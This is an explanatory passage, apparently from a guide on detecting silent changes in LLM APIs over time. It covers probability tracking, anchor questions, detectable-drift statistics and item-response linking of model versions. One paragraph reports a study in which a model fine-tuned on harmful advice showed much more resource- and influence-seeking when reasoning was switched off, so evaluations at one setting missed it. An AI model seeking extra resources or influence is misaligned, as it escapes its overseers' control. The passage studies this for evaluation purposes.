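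Nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of GPT-6, so testers have to compare the service's current outputs with earlier ones. *You've Changed* (2025) does this by collecting texts on two dates and applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares how a measured property is distributed in two samples.

Collecting long texts every day is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gave to it and the alternatives. This costs an estimated $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the method of *Model Equality Testing*. The researchers checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Open models accounted for 34 of the changes, though users might expect those models to be the most stable. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two companies replied that they couldn't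 share details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

Many services don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change in the model can noticeably shift how often each token appears, so the tester only has to count them. In laboratory tests, the method was about as accurate as those that use probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that doesn't use them.

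These tests can all detect a change in the model, but none can show whether it now reasons better or worse. They are most useful for deciding when to repeat a set of reasoning questions, which the tester does whenever one of them detects a change.

### Planning a comparison across time

The best remedy is to test both versions in the same period, while both are still available. A program can send each question to each version several times, with all the requests in random order. When a company announces that it will retire the old version, the tester should run that version on every question that may matter later, including some that are too hard for it.

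Specifying dated snapshots prevents the model from changing if the company points an alias to another version during the test. It doesn't prevent serving faults or substitutions by an intermediary, so it is best to use the company's own API and record the model name returned with each answer.

The tester should save the complete request, including the system prompt, reasoning effort and tools, along with the complete answer, the number of reasoning tokens and the time. Unlike a table of percentages, saved answers can be graded again and can show why a model failed. They would have shown within minutes that GPT-4's code failed in June 2023 because of a few added formatting marks.

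Anchor questions are a fixed set that the tester repeats at every date. If the same snapshot's score on them changes by more than chance would explain, something other than the version has changed. Like other test questions, they should be private and of medium difficulty. When a new version gets nearly all of them right, the tester can replace a few at a time, asking the old and new questions together once so that scores from before and after the change can still be compared.

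An open model on the tester's own computer is a useful control, because its weights can't change. These scores are invented.

| | March | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, then new version | 70% | 78% | 8 |
| Open model, same weights | 52% | 56% | 4 |

The open model hasn't changed since March, so its 4-point rise comes from chance or from a change in the test, such as a more lenient grader. If a change in the test raised both models' scores equally, subtracting the open model's rise leaves a real gain of about 4 points for the new version. The subtraction adds the open model's chance error to the result, and it can't correct for changes on the company's own servers.

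### The smallest drift a test could have detected

A finding of no change means little unless the tester also reports how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan's October 2026 study shows how to calculate this. The study measures disposition, such as whether a model accepts oversight or helps with harmful requests, but the same method works for reasoning.

Kaplan began with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. In 40 such comparisons on one set of questions, the samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero twice, as expected by chance.

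The minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, is 2.8 standard errors. Suppose a tester asks 50 anchor questions ten times each in March and again in September, and the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. If nothing else varies, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × (1/6)/10/50), or 2.6 percentage points, so the minimum detectable drift is about 7 points. With 200 questions, it would be about 3.6 points.

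If the September score is 2 points lower, the tester can also report an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% interval. Here the interval runs from −6.2 to +2.2, so the bound is ±6.2 points. An honest tester would report that they detected no drift but can't rule out a fall of 6 points.

Kaplan found that an unchanged model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Two samples taken a few minutes apart may miss this variation, so a tester should repeat the null test on several days. In the example, a 3-point difference between March and September would be within this variation, even with thousands of questions.

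The result applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. When asked about seeking extra resources or influence, the model scored within 3 points of a copy trained on good advice if reasoning was switched on, but 30 points worse if it was switched off. A drift test run at high reasoning effort could similarly miss a change that affects everyone who uses quick answers.

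### Linking versions that never met

Sometimes the old version has gone and its questions were too easy for the new one, so the two have no scores in common. A third model that answered both sets of questions can connect them. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a right answer is

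P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With every slope equal to 1, this is the formula behind Arena's ranking on another scale, with a question in place of the opposing chatbot.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the formula to whole benchmarks. Each model gets one ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A program then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

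In this invented example, the old version took only the easy benchmark and the new one only the hard benchmark.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | Not tested |
| Linking model | 80% | 30% |
| New version | Not tested | 50% |

With both slopes set to 1, ability minus difficulty is ln(P/(1 − P)). On the easy benchmark this is 0.41 for the old version and 1.39 for the linking model, a gap of 0.98. On the hard benchmark it is −0.85 for the linking model and 0 for the new version, a gap of 0.85. The new version is therefore 1.83 units above the old one. The formula predicts that the new version would have scored about 90% on the easy benchmark and the old version about 14% on the hard one.

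Each link adds its own chance error. If both benchmarks have 200 questions, the 95% interval for the predicted 90% runs from about 85% to 94%.

The result also depends on the slopes, and four scores are too few to estimate them. If the hard benchmark's slope were 0.5, the same scores would put the new version 2.67 units above the old one, and the prediction would rise from 90% to 96%. Epoch's index can estimate slopes because it includes many models with overlapping sets of benchmarks.

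The method also assumes that the linking model stayed the same. If its provider doubled its thinking time between the two tests, the hard benchmark would seem easier than it is, and the formula would underestimate the new version's ability. An open model with fixed settings is a safer link. Contamination has the opposite effect. If the new version has partly memorised a benchmark, the benchmark is easier for that version alone, and the formula treats this advantage as ability.

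The strongest assumption behind a capability index is that one number can describe a model's ability. An update like Llama 3.1, which improved in three subjects and got worse in physics, doesn't fit this assumption well. If the easy benchmark were mostly physics and the hard one mostly law, linking them would compare two different skills. The index is therefore more reliable for measuring progress over several years, when models improve at almost everything, than for comparing two successive versions a few points apart.
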